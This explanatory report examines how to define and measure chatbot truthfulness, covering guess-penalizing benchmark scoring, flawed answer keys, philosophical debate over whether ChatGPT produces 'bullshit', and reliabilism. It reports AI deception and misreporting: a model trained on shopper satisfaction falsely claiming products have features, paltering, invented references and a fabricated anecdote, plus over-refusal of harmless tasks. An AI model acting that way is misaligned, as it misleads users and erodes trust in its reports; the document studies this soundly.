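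The scores described so far give very different reasons to guess:

| Score | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | A guess pays if its chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truth only | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never high enough |
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | Above zero |
| SimpleQA's F-score | Varies | Varies | Varies | Above half the current F-score |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | Above 50 per cent |
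| Stated threshold, *t* = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | Above 75 per cent |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that designers should build it into the benchmarks on which developers already compete. If the penalty is hidden, the question doesn't give a system enough information to determine whether the grader prefers cautious or bold answers, either of which could suit some users.

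Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They used a safeguard against hallucination in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy (from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro). A developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. When each question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

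Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains appropriately when given one may still guess when a user just asks for a date of birth.

### Does the rule still judge content alone?

For a single answer, it does, since a lucky guess still earns the same point as a date from a register.

Over many questions, the rule measures how well a system decides whether to answer. A chatbot that guessed at a thousand birthdays would get about three right, and at *t* = 0.75 it would lose nearly 3,000 points. The highest expected score goes to a system that answers exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. The grader detects this using only a list of right and wrong answers.

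The key also cannot determine how to score an abstention. "I don't know" does not match or contradict any fact about the politician's birth. Its value relative to an error depends on *t*, which someone has to choose by deciding how much harm a wrong answer would do. The negligence standard of Evans and colleagues involves a similar choice about acceptable risk.

So the rule defines a correct answer by its content, then uses correct answers to reward a good process. It does not test honesty. A system that knew the date but replied "I don't know" would get the same zero as one that did not know it.

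The rule also helps only if a system has a usable measure of its own confidence. When Wei and colleagues asked models in the SimpleQA study to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. But when they asked each question 100 times, the most common answer was more likely to be right the more often it came up. For o1-preview, how often that answer came up roughly matched how often it was right. This helps explain why comparing just two answers worked as a safeguard.

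### Right once and right every time

Asking a question repeatedly can also show how far to trust a single right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this, with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three variants. A variant might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture, but requires the same skill.

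Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The main score for a family is the probability that, if four of the six answers to each question were drawn at random, all sixteen would be right. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an ordinary accuracy of 96 per cent but a family score of 33 per cent, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers to the question with the mistake avoid it.

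The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had an ordinary accuracy of 97.8 per cent and a family score of 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 and 63.0 per cent, respectively. On average, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

In the inconsistent cases, a one-shot test would have recorded the model as right or wrong largely by luck. The family score still relies on an answer key, but it measures the system's reliability instead of the truth of a single output. Somebody has to choose the range of uses, and three variants of a mug-counting question cover very little of what users might ask. A wider range would probably give lower scores.

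The results are less informative about factual statements, because most of the questions test vision, spatial reasoning or following rules. The family scores also have no human baseline, because Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat the exercise. People answered the original questions once each and were right 91 per cent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because they hold that a model should not refuse a harmless, simple task. This policy lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points. It is reasonable for a task like counting mugs, but it brings back the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues wanted to remove.

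### Who decides the answer key

The key often comes from Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test of 2,104 questions, chosen because they reflect what users want to know, and its designers confirmed that each answer appears in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia is wrong, a system could lose marks for giving the true answer.

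Designers guard against faulty questions mainly by requiring independent people to agree on the answers. For each SimpleQA question, two people had to agree, and their sources had to include at least two different websites. Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. After setting aside that person's mistakes and the grader's, they found faults in 2.8 per cent of the questions. For instance, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another question asked about an exhibition of John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, which had been shown at the same venue in both 2014 and 2015.

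When comparing sources, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12 per cent, because the answer was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This rate may be higher than 2.8 per cent partly because they had favoured questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong key looks hard because correct answers to it are marked wrong. Easy questions can have similar faults. Of the 251 families that enough people had solved, Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong keys, grading problems and variants that changed the task.

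AI systems now help to write and apply keys. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), which evaluates automatically generated test questions, people check the reference answers with help from GPT-6.1-Sol and make the final decision. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) lets its AI grader accept an answer that conflicts with the key, through a "World Knowledge Override" meant to be used sparingly. The override can correct for errors in the key, but if the grader shares a misconception with the model it is grading, it may mark a falsehood as correct.

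Many questions have no single answer to put in a key. SimpleQA narrowed such questions or left them out. Its writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so they had to ask which city or which company. Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges for numerical answers. The key for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Neither method would help with questions about the effects of a minimum wage or the ethics of euthanasia, where people may most want to know whether they can trust a chatbot.

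Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they sidestepped the harder problem to get something they could measure. They succeeded. When they read 300 graded answers themselves, they disagreed with the grader on only two. They leave open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers.

These tests mostly fail to penalize misleading truths. Suppose the question is whether Mary has seen Valentino this week and the key is "yes". If she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, she neither gives nor contradicts the answer, so SimpleQA's grader should mark the reply as not attempted. TruthfulQA would count it as truthful. Haas and colleagues also tell the grader to consider only the part of a reply that answers the question and to ignore anything else that does not contradict the key, because long replies caused grading errors. As a result, a correct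 date of birth followed by an invented career gets full marks.

The last difficulty is that a model may have memorised the answer key. Models have to memorise some facts. As *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) points out, nobody can work out from general knowledge that a particular hacking contest began in 2014. A model that learned the date from an encyclopaedia has passed fairly. If it learned the date from a leaked key, its answer is just as true, but its score will overstate how well it does on other questions.

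Designers keep some questions secret to guard against leaked answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps half of its questions private, and Kelly and colleagues keep about four-fifths of theirs private. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, which suggests that leaked answers explain little of those scores.

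Keeping test questions secret does not stop a model from recalling the answer to a similar question. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model accepted a false premise or answered the well-known version of a puzzle that Kelly and colleagues had altered. A test that used only the original puzzles would have marked those textbook answers as correct.

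## The dispute over whether ChatGPT produces bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argued that ChatGPT's correct answers have the same fault as its mistakes, because it produces both without any concern for truth. Some critics replied that we should judge what a chatbot states, not how it came to state it. Philosophers in this debate call the first approach process-based and the second output-based. Both approaches define bullshit rather than truthfulness, so an output that is not bullshit may still be false.

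### Frankfurt and Cohen

Philosophers took up the word after Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay "On Bullshit". In the 2026 talk *Output first*, Wyatt sums up Frankfurt's account in two conditions. People bullshit if they assert something without caring whether it is true, and intend to hide this indifference from their audience.

A politician is bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense, if she tells a crowd that its people make the town wonderful when she has no idea whether that is true and doesn't mind whether anyone believes it, as long as she seems sincere. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter can ignore it. The politician's remark may still happen to be true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit "need not be false",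 but that the bullshitter always misrepresents "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

In 2002 G. A. Cohen pointed out a kind of bullshit that Frankfurt had left out, academic writing so unclear that nobody, including its author, could make it clear. He had certain French Marxists in mind. Cohen's test applies to the text regardless of the writer's state of mind, so an author who sincerely believes every word can still produce bullshit. Frankfurt agreed that such writing is also bullshit.

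### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues want to replace the word "hallucination" with "bullshit", a term they take from Frankfurt. "Hallucination" suggests that a chatbot has misperceived something, but an LLM perceives nothing, and it produces falsehoods by the same procedure as truths. "Lie" doesn't fit either, since liars believe that what they say is false. Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, as Frankfurt's second condition requires, and soft bullshit if not.

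Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it has intentions, they must reflect its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that passes for human writing. True sentences often serve that purpose, but only because people tend to write true sentences. Hicks and colleagues admit that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but a rock doesn't produce text that looks like assertions.

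Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. Developers shaped ChatGPT through something like artificial selection, and some philosophers think that selection can give a thing a purpose, much as an intention does. If ChatGPT's purpose is to seem like a normal conversation partner, it functions to mislead people about what they are talking to. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that this argument relies on controversial views about minds.

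On this view, whether an answer is bullshit does not depend on whether it is true. The chatbot that correctly guesses a politician's date of birth is producing bullshit, and so, it seems, is the chatbot that finds the date in a register. Hicks and colleagues hold that a chatbot connected to a database writes its queries and reports using the same word prediction it uses for everything else, and that it uses the database only to make its text more convincing. Their account is therefore harsher than the process accounts of truthfulness described earlier, all of which count a correct date from a good source as truthful. The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece, applies the same reasoning to LLMs in general, arguing that they take no interest in anything and so all their output is bullshit, "even if most of it is in fact true".

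### Is a chatbot indifferent to truth?

The claim about ChatGPT's design fits pretraining, but it fits post-training less well because post-training also rewards correct answers. The argument from selection then counts against Hicks and colleagues, because if selection for humanlike text gives a system the purpose of seeming human, selection for correct answers should give it, at least in part, the purpose of being correct.

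They could argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions at all, its training does not matter. But a speaking clock has no intentions either, and nobody calls its sentences about the time bullshit, presumably because its makers built it to keep time. If that design excuses the clock, training for correct answers should count in ChatGPT's favour. The Bachelor raises a similar objection, that the people who make LLMs surely care about truth even if LLMs don't.

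Post-training can reward unfounded answers as well as true ones, so its effect on truthfulness depends on the subject. A chatbot may track the truth closely in arithmetic but hardly at all when asked for an obscure person's birthday. "Indifferent to truth" may fairly describe the birthday answer, but it describes the whole system poorly.

Hicks and colleagues also defend their term on practical grounds. People who think chatbots hallucinate will try to connect them to real sources, and in 2024 this had not worked well. It has worked much better since then. Models with web search have scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified.

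The philosopher Sarah Fisher, who also replied in 2024, thinks that LLMs can bullshit but need not. She objects that only a speaker can be indifferent to what it says, and an LLM may not be a speaker, just as stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" have not greeted anyone. Fisher therefore offers a definition that doesn't refer to mental states: a system bullshits when it answers a request for facts without having assessed whether the answer is true. Unaided word prediction meets this definition, but a chatbot doesn't meet it if it checks its draft against other sources or passes a calculation to a program that can do it.

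In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time that John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, a crowd of photographers and a soaked but smiling Major. When given the same request a month later, it replied that there was no record of any such incident.

Fisher's standard is lenient enough to allow false answers and poor sources, so a chatbot that took a wrong date from a careless fan page would not be bullshitting. It is harder to decide what counts as assessing an answer. ChatGPT may have begun to check its answers between October and November, or OpenAI may have retrained it so that word prediction alone produced the better reply. Fisher could not tell which from the conversations. If it was retraining, the November reply would still be bullshit by Fisher's definition, even though it was correct and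 the retraining was an improvement.

### Judging the output

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan argued in 2025 that a definition of LLM bullshit should concern outputs. Wyatt finds three reasons in their paper. First, models trained for correctness appear to track the truth, so indifference can't explain why they still produce bullshit, but flaws in the outputs such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic, shallowness or false profundity can. Second, Hicks and colleagues compare the LLM to a human bullshitter, who is at least capable of caring about the truth, but whether an LLM is capable of this is highly contentious. Third, an output-based account can classify some outputs as bullshit and not others.

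Wyatt illustrates the last reason with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth and receives five plausible references, none of which exist. In the other, he asks Claude to assess a draft paper as a tough referee for the journal *Mind* would. In its report, Claude identifies significant flaws he had missed, and he improves the paper. Hicks and colleagues have to call both the references and the report bullshit, although the word is natural for the references and strange for the report.

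This is a serious problem for them, because a label that applies to everything a chatbot produces doesn't help anyone decide which answers to rely on. It is less of a problem for process accounts in general. Wyatt concedes that a more sophisticated process account might explain the bullshit that truth-trained models produce and still apply the label selectively. Fisher's definition already does much of this, since it ascribes no attitudes to LLMs and doesn't classify a chatbot as bullshitting when it has looked up its references. It conflicts with an output-based account mainly when a chatbot checks its sources and still returns something worthless, such as a hopelessly shallow summary.

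Other critics have rejected the charge of bullshit outright, and at least one thinks that Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan all failed to answer Hicks and colleagues fully on their own terms. Some of this argument is about education. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* describes teachers who accept that chatbots hallucinate and make errors of logic, but use them in class and train students to question their output. This policy could be sensible under either definition.

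Gunkel and Coghlan did not develop their account in detail, so Wyatt turns to Florian Cova, who argued in *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) that some bullshit tracks the truth. In Wyatt's version of Cova's example, a tourist in Nice points at a dish on a menu and the waiter translates its name as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The tourist orders it and gets sardines in oil. The name was not chosen at random, and an experienced diner might have guessed what it meant.

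Cova defines bullshit as an assertion that seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but that a minimally competent person who looked closely would find much less interesting. An interesting contribution answers a question that matters to the people inquiring, and does so in a surprising or illuminating way.

On Wyatt's simpler account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. An assertion is more likely to be bullshit if it is vague, trivial, irrelevant, inaccurate or unsupported by evidence. The invented references are bullshit because they did not help Wyatt find real articles, but the referee's report is not, because it furthered his aim of improving his paper.

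### Has usefulness replaced truth?

Wyatt's definition does not mention truth. This often makes no difference, because a false date is no use to someone who wants to know when a politician was born. Here the definition agrees with the content account of truthfulness in all four cases. For example, the lucky guess passes both, and the date copied from a mistyped register fails both, even though the chatbot did nothing wrong in copying it.

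But an output can be useful without being true, and vice versa. If the user already knew the politician's birthday, a correct answer from an official register furthers none of their aims, so it counts as bullshit. Or suppose Claude's report had accused Wyatt's paper of a fallacy it did not contain, and he had found a real mistake while rereading the passage. The false accusation would have furthered his aim, so it would not count as bullshit.

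Wyatt offers this usefulness test only as a definition of bullshit. As a definition of truthfulness, it would wrongly exclude true statements that are useless and include false ones that are useful. It is more plausible for bullshit, since the sardines example shows that a statement can be close to the truth and still be hot air. Even so, calling a correct, well-sourced date bullshit because the user already knew it stretches the word a long way.

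The sardine example is also a problem for the simplified version. The waiter's answer tells the tourist that the dish is seafood, which is some help in choosing dinner, although Wyatt says the answer furthers none of the tourist's aims. If that help counts, the answer is not bullshit under the simplified version. Cova's definition fits the example better because it compares how interesting an assertion seems with how interesting it is, and the waiter's answer can be slightly informative and still be much less interesting than it seems.

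### Lucky truths

Defenders of a process account can object that judging outputs excuses statements that are true only by luck. Suppose one of ChatGPT's five invented references turns out to exist, with the right author and year. Judged as an output, it is not bullshit because it furthers Wyatt's aim, although ChatGPT produced it in the same way as the other four. Wyatt also can't tell which reference is real until he has searched for them all, and by then he no longer needs to know whether each one counts as bullshit. Hicks and colleagues make the related point that if we find fault only with a chatbot's errors, we take the wrong attitude to it when it gets things right.

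Wyatt gives a partial answer by defining the activity of bullshitting separately from bullshit. He says a system is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Guessing birthdays is such a process, so a chatbot that guesses a birthday correctly was bullshitting, even though its answer isn't bullshit.

He gives the example of a user who asks an LLM when Sally Hemings was born. The LLM is disposed to produce bullshit in response if its developers trained it only on recent medical articles and trained it to answer every question directly, but not if they trained it on early American history and trained it to answer directly only when it has the information.

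Wyatt calls this definition output-based because it depends on how often a process yields bad outputs. But under this definition, a lucky guess is defective because of the process behind it, which is what supporters of process-based accounts wanted. As with other definitions based on methods, whether an output is bullshit also depends on how we describe the process. A good chatbot seldom produces bullshit when "answering questions", but nearly always does when "naming the birthdays of people it knows nothing about". The threshold of "more often than not" is also lenient, since a chatbot that invented 40 per cent of its references would not be bullshitting when it supplied one.

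### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure both the process and the output. They treat AI systems as having beliefs and intentions, at least in effect, and define a model's belief as the probability it assigns to a statement and its intention as the outcome its behaviour prioritises.

Their Bullshit Index measures how loosely a model's claims follow its beliefs. For each statement they record *p*, the probability the model puts on its being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model tells the user that it is true and 0 if it says that it is false. They obtain *p* by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first word-piece of its answer. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*:

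*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *m*₁ is the average of *p* over the statements the model claims are true, *m*₀ is the average over those it claims are false, *σ* is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims instead that only the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 are true, *r* is 0 and the index is 1, the maximum. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also has an index of 0.01, because it is lying consistently, and lying requires attention to what one believes. An honest mistake also keeps the index low, because the claim matches the model's belief, even though the belief is wrong.

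The main experiment put two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, in the position of a shopping assistant. A customer wanted a particular feature, such as an OLED screen, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product said that it had the feature, said that it lacked it, or left the matter open. Liang and colleagues ran 3,600 of these scenarios and compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in this case rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. Another model classified the assistant's claims. For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

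| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. Meanwhile, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 per cent.

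These results count against the view that LLMs are always indifferent to truth. The index can't exceed 1, so it must have been about 0.7 or lower before the training, which means the model's claims partly followed its beliefs. Hicks and colleagues could answer that a model can follow its own confidence without caring about the truth. They would then need to explain what caring adds in a system that may have no attitudes.

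The experiment is also narrow. Both models are small and old, and the training rewarded pleasing a shopper, so the results provide little evidence about training that rewards correct answers. The first token of a multiple-choice answer may be a poor indicator of what a model believes, and other researchers measure beliefs differently.

The results for two larger models are also inconsistent. Liang and colleagues report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, with correlations of −0.48 and −0.13. By their own formula, those correlations would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87. All six pairs of figures in the table would fit if the correlations were ten times smaller, so a decimal point was probably misplaced. If the correlations are right as printed, GPT-4o-mini tended to claim the opposite of what its own probabilities favored, which is closer to lying than to bullshit.

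To study outputs, Liang and colleagues had a model look for four flaws: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Mary's reply about Valentino's illness is an example of paltering, which a test that only counted false statements would miss. All four flaws became more common after the training, and paltering became the most harmful. Its estimated harm to the shopper, on the study's scale of how good a purchase was, rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the harm from unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

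Although people can see the outputs, they don't readily agree on which are bullshit. In two studies with 1,500 participants in total, agreement on the labels ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model used for labelling matched the majority view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and in every case where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Its labels therefore reflect majority opinion fairly well, but the majority was slim on many answers.

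### The BS-meter

In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) looked for bullshit in wording alone. They reject the claim that chatbots necessarily produce bullshit, because developers can connect a chatbot to an arithmetic program or to trusted sources. They find it more defensible to say that chatbots usually produce it.

Researchers took the titles of 1,000 articles in the journal *Nature* and had ChatGPT write its own article for each, following the journal's instructions to authors. ChatGPT's articles included tables of invented data and long stretches of vague, scientific-sounding prose. The researchers then trained two programs to tell the real articles from the imitations, one using word frequencies and the other using the contexts in which words appeared. Both sorted the articles perfectly. The researchers average the two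 programs' results into a score they call a BS-meter, which runs from 0 (most like *Nature*) to 100 (most like ChatGPT).

They applied it to texts that, as far as they knew, neither scientists nor ChatGPT had written. Forty-five British party manifestos, a kind of writing George Orwell despised, averaged 49.4, compared with 9.4 for 45 transcripts of everyday speech. Fifty texts associated with what the anthropologist David Graeber called bullshit jobs, which even the people who do them consider pointless, averaged 52.5, compared with 28.9 for 50 texts associated with other work.

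The meter clearly detects something, but that may not be bullshit. Manifestos are formal writing and the transcripts are speech, which could explain much of the difference between them. An early version of the word-counting program identified *Nature* articles by the word "fig", until the researchers removed the word. Trevisan and colleagues concede that they can't say for certain what kind of language the meter detects.

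Neither program was trained to detect whether a sentence was true or useful, so an accurate and helpful answer in ChatGPT's usual style could score badly. Some results for particular jobs fit poorly with the name "BS-meter". Texts by or about prize-winning compliance officers, which the researchers chose as examples of bullshit work, averaged 24.4. Texts from whistleblowers, public health educators and human rights groups, which they chose because these organisations exist to report the truth, averaged 40.2.

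## Trusting an output because the method is reliable

A chatbot's wording is little help in deciding whether to believe it, and it is hard to establish whether the chatbot is indifferent to truth. A user might do better to ask how often the method behind the answer gets things right. Reliabilism, a philosophical theory that predates chatbots, takes this kind of approach, and some philosophers have since applied it to computers.

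### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to hold it, a view known as process reliabilism. Eyesight, memory and careful reasoning usually produce true beliefs, so the beliefs they produce are justified. Wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones, so a belief based on a guess is unjustified even if it is true. The theory does not specify exactly what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share need not be 100 per cent but must presumably be well above 50.

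Goldman has a separate rule for reasoning, because even faultless reasoning can lead to a falsehood if it starts from one. An inferred belief is justified if the reasoning reliably leads from true beliefs to true beliefs and the person was justified in the beliefs they started with. Similarly, a chatbot that summarises web pages may rarely misreport a page, but its summaries can still be false if the pages it finds are wrong.

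Process reliabilism defines justified belief, not truth, and Goldman did not offer it as a definition of truthful statements. Calling an output truthful because a reliable method produced it extends the theory from what a person may believe to what a system states, and that extension needs its own defence. It sounds natural to say that a person was justified in believing something false, but much stranger to call a false statement truthful.

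### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, such as models of an epidemic. A simulation runs through far too many steps for anyone to check, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. If researchers had to check every step before believing a result, they could hardly believe any. Durán and Formanek argue that believing a result is justified if the simulation that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism.

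On Goldman's theory, a process can justify a belief even if nobody knows that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more. Researchers who call a simulation reliable must give reasons, and the methods that supply those reasons must be reliable too. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. They name four sources of reliability:

- Verification and validation: verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
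- Robustness analysis: researchers build several models with different structures and look for results that they share.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations: programmers keep techniques that worked in earlier programs and drop those that failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range.

To illustrate robustness analysis, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other treated whole populations as uniform groups. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that a larger share of the population would be infected, by 5 to 10 per cent. This is a reason to trust the predicted timing but be more careful about the predicted size.

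Some of this applies to chatbots. A benchmark, for example, is a form of validation. Asking a chatbot the same question several times looks like robustness analysis but is weaker, because all the answers come from one model and may repeat the same mistake.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: a system's technical performance, the scientific concepts and theories built into it, and the debates through which scientists and others come to accept or reject it. He argues that good technical performance is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a program on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its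 accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original program had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still thinks the program gave nobody a justified belief that a particular person was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, which the program did not take into account.

This conclusion is surely right, but reliability may not explain it. If the program sorted new faces correctly about 95 per cent of the time, Goldman's theory would seem to count the beliefs it produced as justified. Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. If he is right, the program is unreliable and its test score was misleading. But he also seems to require sound science for its own sake, which makes justification depend on more than how often a system is right.

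### The generality problem

A method can count as reliable under one description and unreliable under another, as with the mistyped register, and process reliabilism has no rule for choosing the description. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Suppose that 92 per cent of the questions people ask a chatbot are about well-documented topics, and that it answers 99 per cent of these correctly. The other 8 per cent are obscure, and it gets 60 per cent of them right. Its overall rate is

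0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.959,

or about 96 per cent. Now someone asks for the date of birth of a little-known local politician, and we have to decide which figure applies to the answer.

| Description of the process | Share of true answers |
|---|---|
| Answering a question | 96% |
| Answering a well-documented question | 99% |
| Answering an obscure question | 60% |
| Answering this question on this occasion | 100% or 0% |

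If a truthful output must come from a method that is right at least 90 per cent of the time, the answer is truthful under the first description and untruthful under the third. The lower figure is the better guide for the user because the overall figure does not show that obscure questions, though rare, produce more than three-quarters of the chatbot's errors.

But it is hard to say why we should stop at "obscure questions". The chatbot may do better on politicians than on musicians, and better on politicians from some countries than others. If we keep dividing the cases wherever a division affects the success rate, we reach the last row of the table. There, a method counts as reliable whenever its answer is true, so the process account becomes the content account. The philosophers Dutant and Olsson raised this objection against one attempt to solve the generality problem.

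Reliabilists have several replies. Jack Lyons identifies a process by the mental procedure a person follows and the conditions that affect it, such as the lighting. Others rely on ordinary people's descriptions, since people tend to agree on them. Goldman points out that the problem is not limited to beliefs. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can tell that her method is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. That is true, but the chatbot's user already has two figures and needs to know which to use.

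The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued in 2024 that such replies don't lead to the lower figure. Whether the politician is famous or obscure, the chatbot follows the same procedure and the user believes whatever it says. Anyone describing either case would say that the user "got it from the chatbot". Buijsman therefore keeps the broad description of the process but measures its reliability over a narrower range of cases.

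Buijsman's main argument is that AI systems are unreliable if every possible input counts. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues showed an image recogniser pictures of vehicles at unusual angles, and it got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong. Yet people can surely learn something from such a program when it is given ordinary photographs. Buijsman concludes that only cases similar to the actual one should count. These are cases with similar inputs where the system gave a similar answer or should have given one.

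How reliable a program is at guessing people's gender from photographs depends on whose photographs we count. In a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, accuracy was about 99 per cent for lighter-skinned men but as low as 65.3 per cent for darker-skinned women. On Buijsman's view, a user could be justified in believing the program about a white man but not about a black woman. Similarly, we should judge the chatbot's answer about the politician's date of birth by its accuracy on other obscure people, so the relevant figure is near 60 per cent, not 96.

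This is a sensible result, but Buijsman has no rule for how wide the range should be. A person who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, and would be perfectly reliable if the range included only that problem. If the range is too wide, it again includes the scooters and parachutes. Buijsman also requires that the system's success within the range not be an accident, but leaves explaining what that means to future work.

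Similarity is particularly hard to define for text. Two questions may differ only in a surname, even though one person has a dozen biographies and the other has none. We could define similarity by how well documented a person is, but we would be choosing that feature because we know it affects accuracy, whereas Buijsman wants to fix the range independently of whether the system is reliable within it.

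The figures also go out of date. Weather forecasts have become more reliable over the past twenty years, while systems that predicted what shoppers would buy suddenly became less reliable when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a single percentage of true outputs makes no sense for a chatbot, because its accuracy depends on the topic and wording of the question, and because its developers may change the chatbot between conversations. This is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but developers could publish separate figures for each version and each kind of question. Users would then at least know that the chatbot in the example is much less accurate about obscure people.

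### False answers from reliable methods

Even on well-documented questions, the chatbot gives one false answer in a hundred. If reliability alone made an output truthful, that answer would be as truthful as the other 99. A defender of the reliable-method definition can accept this and compare the false answer to a date copied from a register where a clerk had mistyped it. One could instead apply "truthful" only to systems, so that a chatbot is truthful if it seldom states falsehoods. One could also require an output to be both true and reliably produced. This would exclude lucky guesses and honest mistakes, but someone would have to establish the facts as well as assess the method.

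A method with a low error rate can still make a disastrous mistake. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses an objection by Humphreys, who holds that a single mistake can be bad enough to make us stop regarding a system as reliable. Suppose a face recognition program used in criminal investigations has an excellent record and then identifies the wrong suspect. Its success rate barely changes, but Humphreys thinks we would have grounds to stop trusting it.

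Durán replies that errors like this occur when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He describes when people should suspend or revise their judgement that a system is reliable. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself soon after its launch in 1996. Some of its navigation software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. On the new rocket, a number representing horizontal velocity became too large for the space the software had set aside for it. Engineers had not adequately checked that the old software suited the new rocket.

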